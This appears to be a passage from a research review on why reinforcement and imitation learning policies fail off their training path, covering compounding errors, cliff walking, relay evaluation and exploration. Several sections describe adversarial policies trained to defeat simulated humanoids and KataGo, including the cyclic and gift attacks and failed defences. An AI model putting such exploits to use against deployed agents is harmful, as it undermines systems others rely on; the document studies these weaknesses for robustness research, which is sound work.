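A robot's motor commands are continuous numbers, and a learner almost never outputs exactly the same number as the expert. If each action is scored as right or wrong, almost all of them are wrong, so the error rate ε is close to 1 and the classical bound gives no useful limit. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures how far each action is from the expert's, and proves that errors can compound exponentially under this measure.

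Errors can grow exponentially even when the machine is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. In one construction, every method that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from demonstrations alone has some problem on which the policy's error in use, over T steps, is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a cap. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

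A stable machine can become unstable under the wrong control rule. In a simplified example, the motor of the machine with a = 0.9 may be wired either way, so that the command u is either added to x or subtracted from it. An expert who knows the wiring uses u = −0.8x if the command is added and u = 0.8x if it is subtracted, which cuts the error to a tenth at each step. With the wrong rule, the error grows by a factor of 1.7 per step. A learner can't tell which rule is right from demonstrations that never leave x = 0. Doing nothing would be safe here, but in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, a learner that did nothing would copy the expert badly even in the demonstrated states.

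If the machine may be unstable on its own, then for some problems, any algorithm that learns only from the expert's demonstrations will let small deviations grow exponentially. Plain cloning avoids this if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path. Data from a performer who strays a little and corrects can therefore be better for training than data from a near-perfect one.

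Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, describe stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. They prove that if a machine is stable on its own, a learner can avoid exponential growth in errors by *action chunking*, committing to a sequence of actions before observing the state again. Controllers normally use feedback to correct errors, but a poor learner's feedback can amplify them, as u = 0.3x did. A long enough chunk lets the machine's own stability shrink the errors before the learner responds to them. For machines without this stability, they add noise to the expert's actions while recording, which is one of several ways to train with noise.

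Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether robot tasks have this stability by disturbing one action on twelve simulated manipulation tasks, typically by about as much as the policy's usual error. The robot then either carried out the remaining actions unchanged or replanned at every step. In most states, the change in the error was too small or too uncertain to classify as growth or shrinkage. Where it was clear, growth was more common, and replanning rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. When the robot replayed the demonstrators' own actions, the median growth rates on two of the tasks were 0.009 and 0.017 per step, which would enlarge an error by about 24% and 50% over the 24-step measurement. Most growth came early, so these rates can't simply be extended over a whole episode.

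Training on the learner's own states can also help when actions are continuous. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that, for one plasma-control problem and under certain regularity conditions, this training reduces the growth of errors over time from exponential to polynomial.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent has no expert to copy. If it learns on-policy, it already trains on the states its own policy visits, as imitation learners do under DAgger. The T²ε bound is therefore no reason to expect a converged agent to fail on an undisturbed run.

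The arithmetic behind the bound still applies if ε is the probability that something pushes the agent off its path. The condition on u also applies, because it concerns whether a good policy could succeed from the new state, which is roughly what makes a state controllable.

DAgger's guarantee applies to the states that the learner reaches by its own actions in the training environment. It does not cover such pushes for either kind of learner, because a gust that never occurred in training can take the learner to other states. A reinforcement learning agent has one advantage over an imitator trained only on good demonstrations, since it makes many mistakes early in training and experiences their consequences. But nobody tells it the right action in an unfamiliar state, so it has to discover how to recover by trial and error, and it may forget how once its mistakes become rare.

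Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bounds apply directly to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset without further interaction, when all the data come from an expert. They hold even if the learner also knows the rewards.

### Cliff walking: fragile without ignorance

Even an agent that has learned every state perfectly can be fragile. The standard example is in the Q-learning section of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An agent has to cross a grid of four rows and twelve columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between these corners are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

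The shortest route takes 13 moves: one up, eleven along the edge and one down. The agent makes ten of these moves from squares directly above the cliff. If each move has a 2% chance of becoming a slip downward, the agent gets past the cliff with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so it falls on about 18% of its attempts. A 17-move route along the top row avoids almost all of this risk.

A fall costs 100 plus an average of 6.5 moves of lost progress. For a small slip probability p, the edge route therefore has an expected cost of about

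$$13 + 10p \times 106.5$$

This exceeds 17 when p is above roughly 0.4%. A 15-move route through the row in between becomes better than the edge route at about 0.2%. Below these rates the edge route is the better choice, and without slips it is optimal. An agent that takes it is fragile because a safety margin had no benefit in its training task, not because it lacks information. It would take a shortest route to the goal from any safe square on the grid, and more data from the same task would not change its choice.

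Once the agent has slipped over the edge, no policy can avoid the penalty, so a fall also doesn't show a failure to recover, and the fourth premise does not apply. The weakness is choosing a route where a single slip is irreversible.

SARSA and Q-learning respond differently to this danger while the agent is still exploring. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent makes a random downward move on 2.5% of its steps, so it would fall on about 22% of its attempts along the edge. SARSA's target depends on the agent's actual next action, so falls lower the values of the squares along the edge by an average of about 2.5 points per move, and the agent learns a safer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning's target ignores that action, so exploratory falls don't affect the value of walking along the edge. The agent learns the shortest route but keeps falling off it, and so earns less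 during training than the SARSA agent. The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* gives a similar example, in which the optimal route near the top of a flight of stairs may be dangerous for a robot that is still exploring.

SARSA stays away from the edge only while exploration continues. Sutton and Barto note that if ε gradually falls, both methods converge to the optimal policy, which follows the edge. By the arithmetic above, the edge becomes the best route once ε is below about 0.8%. Ending exploration can therefore make a policy brittle even without forgetting or confounding, because the agent's random moves were the only reason to stay away from the edge. The designer can restore that reason by including slips in the training task, a form of training with noise.

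### When one update breaks a policy

Policies can also fail after a tiny change to their weights. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied what they call the *return landscape*, the function that maps a policy's weights to its return from a fixed starting state. They took 600 policies from different stages of training with TD3, SAC and PPO. For each policy, they computed 1,000 alternative updates from different batches of data and applied each one separately to the original policy. They ran every updated policy for up to 1,000 steps in a simulator. The policies and environments were deterministic during these tests, so any difference in return came from the update.

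Many policies were close to failure. To measure this, Rahn and colleagues counted how often an update left the return below half its most common value. The share ranged from almost none to roughly 10% of updates, even among policies with similar average returns. In one pair of policies for a hopping robot, the one sensitive to updates had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, while the other stayed upright and very steady.

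The failures were sudden. A successful policy and a failing one from the same set of updates typically collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. The two-legged walker then fell, which ended its episode. The cheetah, whose episodes don't end early, got stuck in a position where it earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered and resumed its normal rate. So the policy could still run after the update, but its actions had changed slightly, and at some point the difference was enough to cause a misstep.

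A push changes the agent's state once but not its policy, so it tests whether that policy can recover. An update changes the policy in every state, including those from which the agent would have to recover. An agent could withstand every reasonable push and still fail after a bad update, or tolerate updates and fail after a push into a state it has never seen. Low sensitivity to updates therefore does not prove out-of-trajectory generalisation, though Rahn and colleagues suggest that it might help an agent cope with unexpected disturbances after training.

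Young and Pugeault cite a proof by Wang and colleagues that the discounted return is guaranteed to vary smoothly with the policy's weights only if λ, the exponential rate at which errors grow, is below −ln γ. Each step multiplies an error by e^λ and discounts its effect on the return by γ, so the effect vanishes over time only if γe^λ is less than 1. With γ = 0.99, the limit is error growth of about 1% per step. Above that limit, the return can be a jagged function of the weights at every scale, so even a very small update can change it substantially.

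*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts a proof by Lee and Yoon that if no small change to the weights lowers the return, then no sufficiently small change to the actions does either. The proof assumes that every small change to the actions can be produced by changing the weights. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) summarises Lee and Yoon's results as showing that policies with flatter rewards were also more robust to disturbed states and rewards. Neither the proof nor these results cover a disturbance that pushes the agent far outside its data.

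One of Rahn and colleagues' experiments suggests that narrow data often didn't cause the sensitivity. They trained new networks to copy TD3 policies on all the states that the original agents had recorded up to that point, and the copies were about as likely as the originals to collapse after an update. So broad data with consistent action labels didn't make the policies less sensitive on average. A gait that is always close to falling has the same problem as the route along the cliff edge, a thin safety margin.

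More stable policies exist near the sensitive ones. When Rahn and colleagues moved in a straight line between the weights of two policies, the return rarely collapsed on the way if both came from the same run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them, but it often collapsed if they came from different runs. They also modified TD3 to reject any update that made the worst outcomes of the next update too much worse. After only 40 updates, the modified version had reduced the risk of collapse more than ordinary training did.

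The rejection method needs a lot of computation because it has to simulate many possible updates. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) instead trained PPO with a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and penalised actions likely to have extreme outcomes. The penalty cut the standard deviation of returns after an update from 799 to 196 on a walking task, but raised it from 265 to 413 on the cheetah task.

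The training method can also affect how much change a policy tolerates. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how large random changes to a policy's weights could get before it failed at its task. Policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on how the study defined failure. Evolution strategies estimate each update from the returns of many randomly altered copies of the policy, so training directly favors weights that still work when slightly altered, much as the cliff walker would learn to stay away from the edge if it sometimes slipped.

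## Tests that start or push agents off their own path

To test out-of-trajectory generalisation, a researcher has to put an agent in states that it doesn't normally visit but that a good policy could handle. For a robot, choosing joint angles and speeds at random doesn't work well, because many of the resulting states are falls that no policy could recover from.

### Relay evaluation

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, took their test states from other agents' successful runs. They define a state as controllable if it occurs in some high-return run with at least L more steps to go. Their test, *relay evaluation*, works like a relay race between agents that have never met:

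1. A trained agent, the "stranger", completes 200 runs, and the researchers keep the 100 with the highest returns.
2. They pick five states from each of these runs, which makes 500 states per stranger.
3. Another agent, trained separately on the same task, takes over from each state. It fails if the robot falls within the next 500 steps.

Lan and colleagues trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four simulated robots. The algorithms were SAC, TD3, PPO and a version of PPO trained to withstand disturbed observations. The table shows the percentage of times an agent fell after taking over from another agent trained with the same algorithm. The figure in brackets is the failure rate when the other agents continued from such states themselves.

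| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0 (0.92) | 60.5 (0.62) | 81.6 (3.9) |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 26.9 (0.78) | 36.9 (0.31) | 70.1 (0.00) |
| Hopper (one leg) | 32.6 (0.37) | 19.8 (0.53) | 56.5 (0.85) |
| Ant (four legs) | 2.7 (0.63) | 10.0 (1.1) | 3.5 (1.0) |

The low figures in brackets show that the states were manageable, and the agents in each cell had the same robot, task and algorithm. Even so, PPO humanoids fell in four-fifths of the states that other PPO humanoids had handled well. The Ant mostly coped, probably because a four-legged robot is hard to tip over.

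SAC had the lowest failure rates overall, which Lan and colleagues tentatively attribute to its entropy bonus. But the comparison is uneven, since the SAC agents trained for three million steps and the PPO agents for one million. Humanoids trained against disturbed observations still fell in 77.0% of the states taken from other humanoids trained the same way.

The rate of falls also depended on which agents supplied the starting states. SAC humanoids fell on 83.8% of the states from PPO agents trained against disturbed observations, but on 16.6% of those from SAC agents with randomly chosen training settings. Lan and colleagues suggest that some of these settings produced slower running, which is easier to take over. The 38.0% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a SAC humanoid would fall across all controllable states.

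### How the humanoids fell

Lan and colleagues observed that each agent balanced the robot by holding its upper body in a particular posture, which differed between agents. An agent that took over had to move the robot from the previous agent's posture to its own without losing balance. Most failures came early. When one SAC agent took over a humanoid from another, the robot fell within 50 steps in about 21% of cases and within 100 steps in about 31%.

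The simulator's definition of a fall was not too strict. When Lan and colleagues let the simulation continue after a fall, about 31% of these attempts still earned a reward of less than 500 over the 500 steps, compared with about 2,800 in a normal run.

The agents' Q-values partly predicted where they would fail. For SAC humanoids, the estimated value of the chosen action averaged 590 in the agent's own states. In other SAC agents' states, it averaged 305 where the agent went on to succeed and 103 where it fell. The estimates varied a lot within each group, so a single low value is weak evidence of an approaching fall. They were also too low for the successes, since the agent then earned almost as much reward as the other agent had. On the Hopper, the estimates were of little use for telling failures from successes, averaging 337 for failures and 355 for successes.

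### Self-Trajectory Augmentation

If agents fail because they have never practised in such states, starting some training runs there should help. Lan and colleagues first tested this using states from extra agents they had trained beforehand. With eight extra agents, the humanoid's failure rate on other SAC agents' states fell from 38.0% to 11.4%. With only one extra agent, the rate rose to 55.7%, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent's way of running.

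Training extra agents is expensive, so Lan and colleagues developed *Self-Trajectory Augmentation* (STA), which uses the agent's own past instead:

1. During training, the agent scores each state it visits by the reward it collects over the next 50 steps. It stores the states that score well by the standards of its latest runs.
2. About nine in ten new runs start from a stored state and last at most 100 steps. The rest start normally and can last 1,000.
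3. To choose a stored state, the agent draws five candidates at random, leaves out any with scores too low by its current standards, and starts from the one with the lowest Q-value.

If no run ended early, about 47% of the agent's experience would come from the restarted runs. The total number of training steps stays the same.

With STA, the humanoid's failure rate on other SAC agents' states fell from 38.0% to 5.8%. On the hardest states, those from PPO agents trained against disturbed observations, it fell from 83.8% to 25.2%. Ordinary performance did not drop. Picking a stored state at random, instead of the least familiar one, left the failure rate at 19.7%. Lan and colleagues tuned the method for each robot, and it requires a simulator that can restart from any stored state, which a physical robot can't do.

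Keeping old data helped much less than returning to old states. The standard replay buffer held one million transitions, so by the end of training it had discarded two-thirds of the agent's experience. An unlimited buffer lowered the humanoid's failure rate only to 34.1%, and raised the Walker2d's from 26.9% to 41.3%. Forgetting caused by discarded data therefore can't explain most of these failures. Many early transitions show an unskilled agent on its way to a fall, whereas a restart lets the agent try its current skills from an old state.

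### Were these small perturbations?

Lan and colleagues also used t-SNE, which places similar data points close together on a plane, to map 5,000 states from each of six humanoid agents. The six sets barely overlapped, even for agents trained with the same algorithm. Distances on a t-SNE map have no direct physical meaning, so the map doesn't show how hard a push it would take to move a robot from one set to another.

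A takeover changes many joint angles and speeds at once, and may start the agent far outside the states it knows. The test supports the second and fourth premises, that narrow data leave a policy unreliable elsewhere and that the agent then fails to recover. Because the change is large, the test provides no evidence for the third, that small perturbations are enough to push the agent outside the states it knows. Lan and colleagues tested only finished agents, so the results also don't show whether the failures increased as exploration ended.

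These experiments used small networks, but researchers still use the algorithms. Jabs and colleagues, for example, trained PPO on simulated walking robots in 2026.

### Altered boards in Amidar

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues made much smaller changes to the Atari game Amidar. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments while avoiding five enemies, and earns points the first time it covers each segment. The researchers built a copy of the game with an editable board and used it to test an improved version of DQN.

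In one example, marking a single segment as already covered before play began cut the agent's score to about a tenth of what it had been, even though the change brought the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. The agent did worst when one to four segments were already covered at the start or the player started in a random place. It often stayed where it was until an enemy caught it, without completing a segment.

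Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each kind of change to check that the altered games were playable. The new agents reached 77% of the normal score with segments covered in advance and 90% with random starting places, so the original agent's failures on those two versions were avoidable. An agent trained with some of the enemies removed reached only 14%, so a low score on that version is weak evidence of poor generalisation.

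The agent may have used the pattern of covered segments to tell how far into the game it was. The game always began the same way and its enemies followed a fixed timetable, so an agent that repeated one route would see the same pattern at the same moment in every game. An extra covered segment would then mislead the agent, just as being held back by a gust would mislead an agent that counts its steps. Witty and colleagues did not test this explanation.

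Most of the edited boards could never arise in normal play, so the agent had no opportunity to practise on them. Witty and colleagues also used states that it could have reached:

- They let the agent play normally and then made it take 10 or 20 random actions.
- They started it partway through games played by people.
- They started it partway through another agent's game, an early form of relay evaluation.

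From these states, the agent's games generally lasted longer than on the edited boards, and its value estimates were more accurate, so the most dramatic failures are weaker evidence about states off the usual path than they first appear. The agent overestimated the value of both kinds of state, whereas the SAC humanoids had underestimated the value of many of theirs, so an agent's value estimate is not a reliable warning of trouble.

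Witty and colleagues saved copies of the agent during training, and the earlier copies coped better with changes to the game, although they scored lower on the normal version. The convergence account predicts this pattern, but the advantage was very small. Starting each training game with 50 random actions had a larger effect, nearly doubling the score from human starting points and on all the edited boards.

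More recent agents have similar weaknesses, as the 2025 tests on altered Atari games showed.

### Pushing robots trained from narrow starts

Pushing the agent tests the third premise more directly. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) studied simulated robots that began every training run in almost the same position. The walker, for example, started upright and close to its normal stride, and a run ended as soon as it fell. The trained walker moved well, but small disturbances made it fall, and it could not get up. A swimming robot could not turn back after a disturbance changed its heading. Rajeswaran and colleagues call such policies "trajectory-centric", meaning they work only in the narrow region they visit during training.

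Many of these policies were linear, meaning each motor command was a weighted sum of the sensor readings. So this kind of brittleness doesn't require a deep network.

Rajeswaran and colleagues then redesigned the tasks. Some runs began with the walker lying on the ground, or with the swimmer facing the wrong way, and falling no longer ended a run. They compared three groups of walkers and hoppers:

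- **Narrow starts, with falls ending the run.** This is close to the standard benchmark.
- **Narrow starts, with runs continuing after a fall.** The agent can learn from the ground if it happens to end up there.
- **Varied starts, with runs continuing after a fall.** The agent regularly has to get up before it can move forward.

In the test, every agent started from the same position, and an outside force pushed the robot for half a second. None of the agents had experienced such a push in training. Those trained with varied starts travelled farthest. They also learned to get up, which shows that lying on the ground was a controllable state.

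The redesign also changed the rewards and some of the robots' masses and motor strengths, so a comparison with the original benchmark can't isolate the effect of starting states. Comparing the second and third groups tests that effect more cleanly, because runs in both continued after a fall. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later varied the starting states without changing the dynamics. A wider range of starting states slowed learning and lowered the reward during training, but produced more robust policies.

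These experiments show that a push can expose gaps in narrow training data, as the third premise requires. But the data were narrow because of the starting positions and the rule that ended runs after a fall, so more random actions might not have filled the gaps. A walker whose run ends when it falls can't learn to get up, however much it explores. Researchers were still studying starting states in 2026, when Weltevrede and colleagues tested agents from new positions in familiar Four Rooms layouts.

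### Opponents trained to exploit an agent

In a two-player game, an opponent can lead an agent off its usual path using only legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such opponents for contests between simulated humanoids. The victims, the agents under attack, had learned through *self-play*, practising against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. The attackers trained with PPO for only 20 million steps to beat a victim whose policy no longer changed.

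In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while an attacker trained to play the blocker won 86%. The attacker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker from the runner by fixing the attacker's position in the runner's input at a typical starting value. The runner then won 99% of games against the attacker, although it did worse against a normal blocker. The runner therefore already had the skills to beat the attacker, and had been falling because of how it responded to seeing an unusual opponent.

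Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this. An opponent that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games against the same runner. Gleave and colleagues also measured how unusual the activity inside the runner's network was, compared with its activity against a normal blocker. The random opponent produced activity almost as unusual as the attacker did, yet the runner nearly always beat it. Narrow training had left weak spots that a deliberate search could find, but most odd behaviour did not hit one. (Random and motionless opponents did win 30% to 50% of games in a penalty shootout, so the results varied between contests.)

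*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides some evidence that broader data can remove such a weakness. In a simple environment, a robot trained with PPO alongside a simulated person who walked at random was later vulnerable to an adversarial person. When the simulated person instead kept to each direction for 5 to 15 steps during training, and so covered more of the space, the attack no longer had a visible effect. According to the paper, covering the space this well may be infeasible in more complex settings.

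Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against its attacker. This cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Training a second runner against both opponents reduced the forgetting. A newly trained attacker then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the original attacker had beaten the original runner. But it won by tripping them, so retraining may have removed the first weakness and forced the new attacker to exploit another.

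### KataGo and the cyclic attack

The humanoids played below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill. KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than people do, is a harder target. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo learned through self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in *visits* per move, and a few dozen are enough for superhuman play.

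Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a fixed copy of KataGo. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but adding a simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped the attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against a version of KataGo with this rule. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker still loses to human amateurs, so it won by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

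KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. By then the position was lost, but the failure began earlier, in positions where a human player would have known how to save the ring.

The weakness is also simple enough for people to exploit. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without help from a computer. The same attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against them.

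### What happened to the defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that about one self-play game in 1,250 started from a position with a ring under attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against an updated network using 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, with the defender playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained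 new attackers against each defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
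| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then finds that a rule against repeating earlier positions prevents it from recapturing.

The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But none of the programs was secure, and training the successful attackers often took a small fraction of the computation used for the defended program, about 6% in the case of the gift attacker.

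### Do narrow self-play data explain the losses?

Wu attributes the weakness to convolutional networks and scarce data. In comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggests that the network estimates a group's safety by adding up its liberties, the empty points next to it, along the chain of stones. In a large ring, this procedure counts the same liberties two or three times, so the ring looks safer than it is. A correct procedure would be harder to learn, and large rings are so rare in self-play that the network gains little from learning it. As evidence, Wu notes that KataGo solves similar problems when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one.

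The transformer result is evidence against the part of this explanation that concerns convolutions, but architecture still seems to matter somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) combined convolutional layers with a transformer and greatly reduced the success rate of cyclic attacks from 70.44%, though Tseng and colleagues note that this network remained vulnerable too.

Since convolutions are not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one. A program that only plays against an equally strong copy of itself may have little reason to explore strange positions. However, they did not train a comparable program without self-play, and they acknowledge that the problem may lie in deep learning more generally.

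The failed defences also show that the network didn't just need more examples than it had originally received, but generalised poorly from the ones it got. After nine rounds, the defender had seen many rings and could beat all but the last of the attackers in the series. New attackers still beat it with rings that differed in size, position or the stones inside them, differences that barely matter to a human player.

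KataGo is weaker evidence about the end of exploration. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on an early version of the network did not work well on later ones, and attacks on the latest version did not work well on the early one. The weaknesses therefore changed during training rather than only appearing at convergence. KataGo was also still training while researchers attacked its successive networks.

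The main findings still stood in 2025, when Tseng and colleagues published their study at AAAI. That December, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* cited the attack on KataGo as an example of the same general weakness. It also described MADRID, a method that searches, without training an attacker, for game situations in which trained agents fail. Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the cyclic weakness. They also suggested training against a varied population of opponents, which would test the self-play explanation more directly.

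## Whether more exploration reduces overfitting

If a policy becomes brittle because exploration ends, an agent that keeps exploring should generalise better. Researchers have tested this mainly in new environments, such as mazes with unfamiliar layouts, and less often in unfamiliar states of the training environment. An agent *overfits* when it does well in its training environments but much worse in new ones of the same kind.

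### What agents memorised

In a simulator, the random seed determines how an episode begins. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on between 1 and 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. In one task, a robot arm throws a ball into a box whose position depends on the seed. The average score on new seeds was −101 after training on one seed, −75 after two and −53 after five, but rose only to −50 with 100. In a harder version, agents had to aim for a particular one of five boxes, and they still overfitted with 100 seeds. When agents trained on a single seed of that version, their performance on new seeds improved slightly, then declined as training continued.

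More exploration would not have solved this. A single seed always puts the box in the same place, so however the arm moves, it never practises with the box anywhere else.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also tested whether agents would memorise arbitrary rewards. They divided the states into three regions and multiplied the reward in some or all of them by a random factor between −1 and 1 that differed from seed to seed. Agents trained on one seed learned the arbitrary rewards. Agents trained on 100 seeds had too many to memorise, so they learned the real reward, as long as enough of it remained. But varied training gave little protection against noisy observations. With noise of variance 0.2, the score of an arm trained on 100 seeds fell from −50 to −94, while the score of an arm trained on one seed fell from −99 to −115.

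In the same year, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents with optimal training rewards could perform drastically differently in tests, and that common ways of adding randomness did not reliably prevent or reveal overfitting. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes Zhang and colleagues' agents as having a high capacity to memorise particular mazes. It reports that random starts and "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, often failed to prevent this.

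This is probably because these techniques move the agent around a maze without changing the walls. They can disrupt a memorised sequence of moves, but an agent that has memorised the whole map can recover from a slip and continue to the goal. It would pass a test with random slips and still fail in a new maze. So a technique that fixes failures off the agent's usual path may not help at all in new environments.

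*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports little success in combining ε-greedy exploration and high entropy bonuses with other methods to reduce overfitting on the platform game CoinRun, and its authors could not explain why.

### Hidden uncertainty in a new environment

Ghosh and colleagues argued in 2021 that a limited set of training environments makes a new environment partly unobservable, even if the agent can see the whole screen. Several policies may fit the training environments equally well, and the agent can't tell by looking which one suits the new environment. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) explains this as treating the perfect policy as an unobserved variable. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting decision problem an *epistemic POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" refers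 to uncertainty that more information could remove. Acting well in such a problem can require trying things out.

Suppose a new maze begins at a junction, and experience from other mazes suggests a 70% chance that the goal is to the left. A wrong turn leads back to the junction. A policy with no memory that always turns left reaches the goal in 70% of such mazes and goes round in circles in the rest. If it turns left only 60% of the time, it always gets there eventually, after an average of

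$$\frac{0.7}{0.6}+\frac{0.3}{0.4}\approx 1.9$$

attempts. An agent that remembers its first try and then switches needs only 1.3. During training, however, an agent that recognises each maze gains nothing from this randomness or memory, so ordinary training gives it no reason to keep either. It commits to one direction in each maze it knows, and in a new maze that commitment may be wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, trains several policies on separate subsets of the training levels and encourages them to agree. Where they still disagree, the combined agent acts more or less at random.

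### Exploring more during training

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, began with a task small enough for the agent to store its Q-values in a table. The agent had to reach the top right corner of a 5×5 grid. It always started in the top left corner during training and in the bottom left during testing. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 2, and every other move gave −0.04. Updating the table's entry for one state leaves the entries for other states unchanged, so any difference in the results had to come from the data and how the agent learned from them.

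They compared ε-greedy exploration with a rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has taken action a in state s, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Each method ran 100 times with each of ten settings. With the settings that gave the best test returns, both methods quickly solved the training task. UCB also reliably found the best route from the new corner, but ε-greedy did much worse there and its results varied widely.

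Both agents did best with extreme settings. The ε-greedy agent did best with ε = 0.9, so nine out of ten of its choices were random. UCB did best with c = 45. With that setting, an action the agent has tried 100 times by step 10,000 has a bonus of about 14, far more than the reward for reaching the goal. The UCB agent therefore kept returning to whatever it had tried least, while the ε-greedy agent explored at random, regardless of how often it had tried each action. Korkmaz notes a proof that algorithms with ε-greedy exploration can take exponentially long to explore a state space.

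Jiang and colleagues relate the result to a bound on how many steps Q-learning takes to get every value right. The bound is inversely proportional to the share of time the exploring agent spends on the state-action pair it visits least.

Coverage was only part of the explanation. SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that updates values along an entire episode at once, generalised better than Q-learning even though both used ε-greedy exploration. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ordinary Q-learning passes information back one step at a time, so it needs many visits to a square to estimate its value accurately, and rarely visited squares can be left with poor estimates.

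Another experiment tested a perturbation directly. The agent trained in a 7×7 grid without wind, but during testing, gusts pushed it two squares off course with a probability of 40%. UCB again did better than ε-greedy exploration. This is good evidence that broader exploration can prepare an agent for being pushed off course, at least when a table can hold every state.

For larger problems, Jiang and colleagues developed EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble). Its network has five output "heads", each of which predicts 200 quantiles of the return, such as the median, for every action. If head i predicts θᵢⱼ for quantile j, and θ̄ⱼ is the average over the M heads, then the spread of the predictions has two parts:

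$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j)^2 \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{ale}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\bar\theta_j-Q)^2$$

N is the number of quantiles and Q is the overall average. Suppose there are two heads with two quantiles each. If both heads predict 0 and 2, their predictions match but the predicted outcome varies, so σ²_epi is 0 and σ²_ale is 1. If one head predicts 0 and 0 while the other predicts 2 and 2, each predicts a certain outcome but the predictions differ, so σ²_epi is 1 and σ²_ale is 0. More data can resolve the difference between heads but not the variability of the outcome, so EDE adds a bonus only for σ_epi.

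EDE also runs 64 copies of the agent that explore to different degrees, with bonus weights from 18 down to about 0.5. Jiang and colleagues added these copies because, once a network has a good policy for the training levels, it may lose its knowledge of states it rarely encounters. Some copies therefore keep exploring heavily until training ends.

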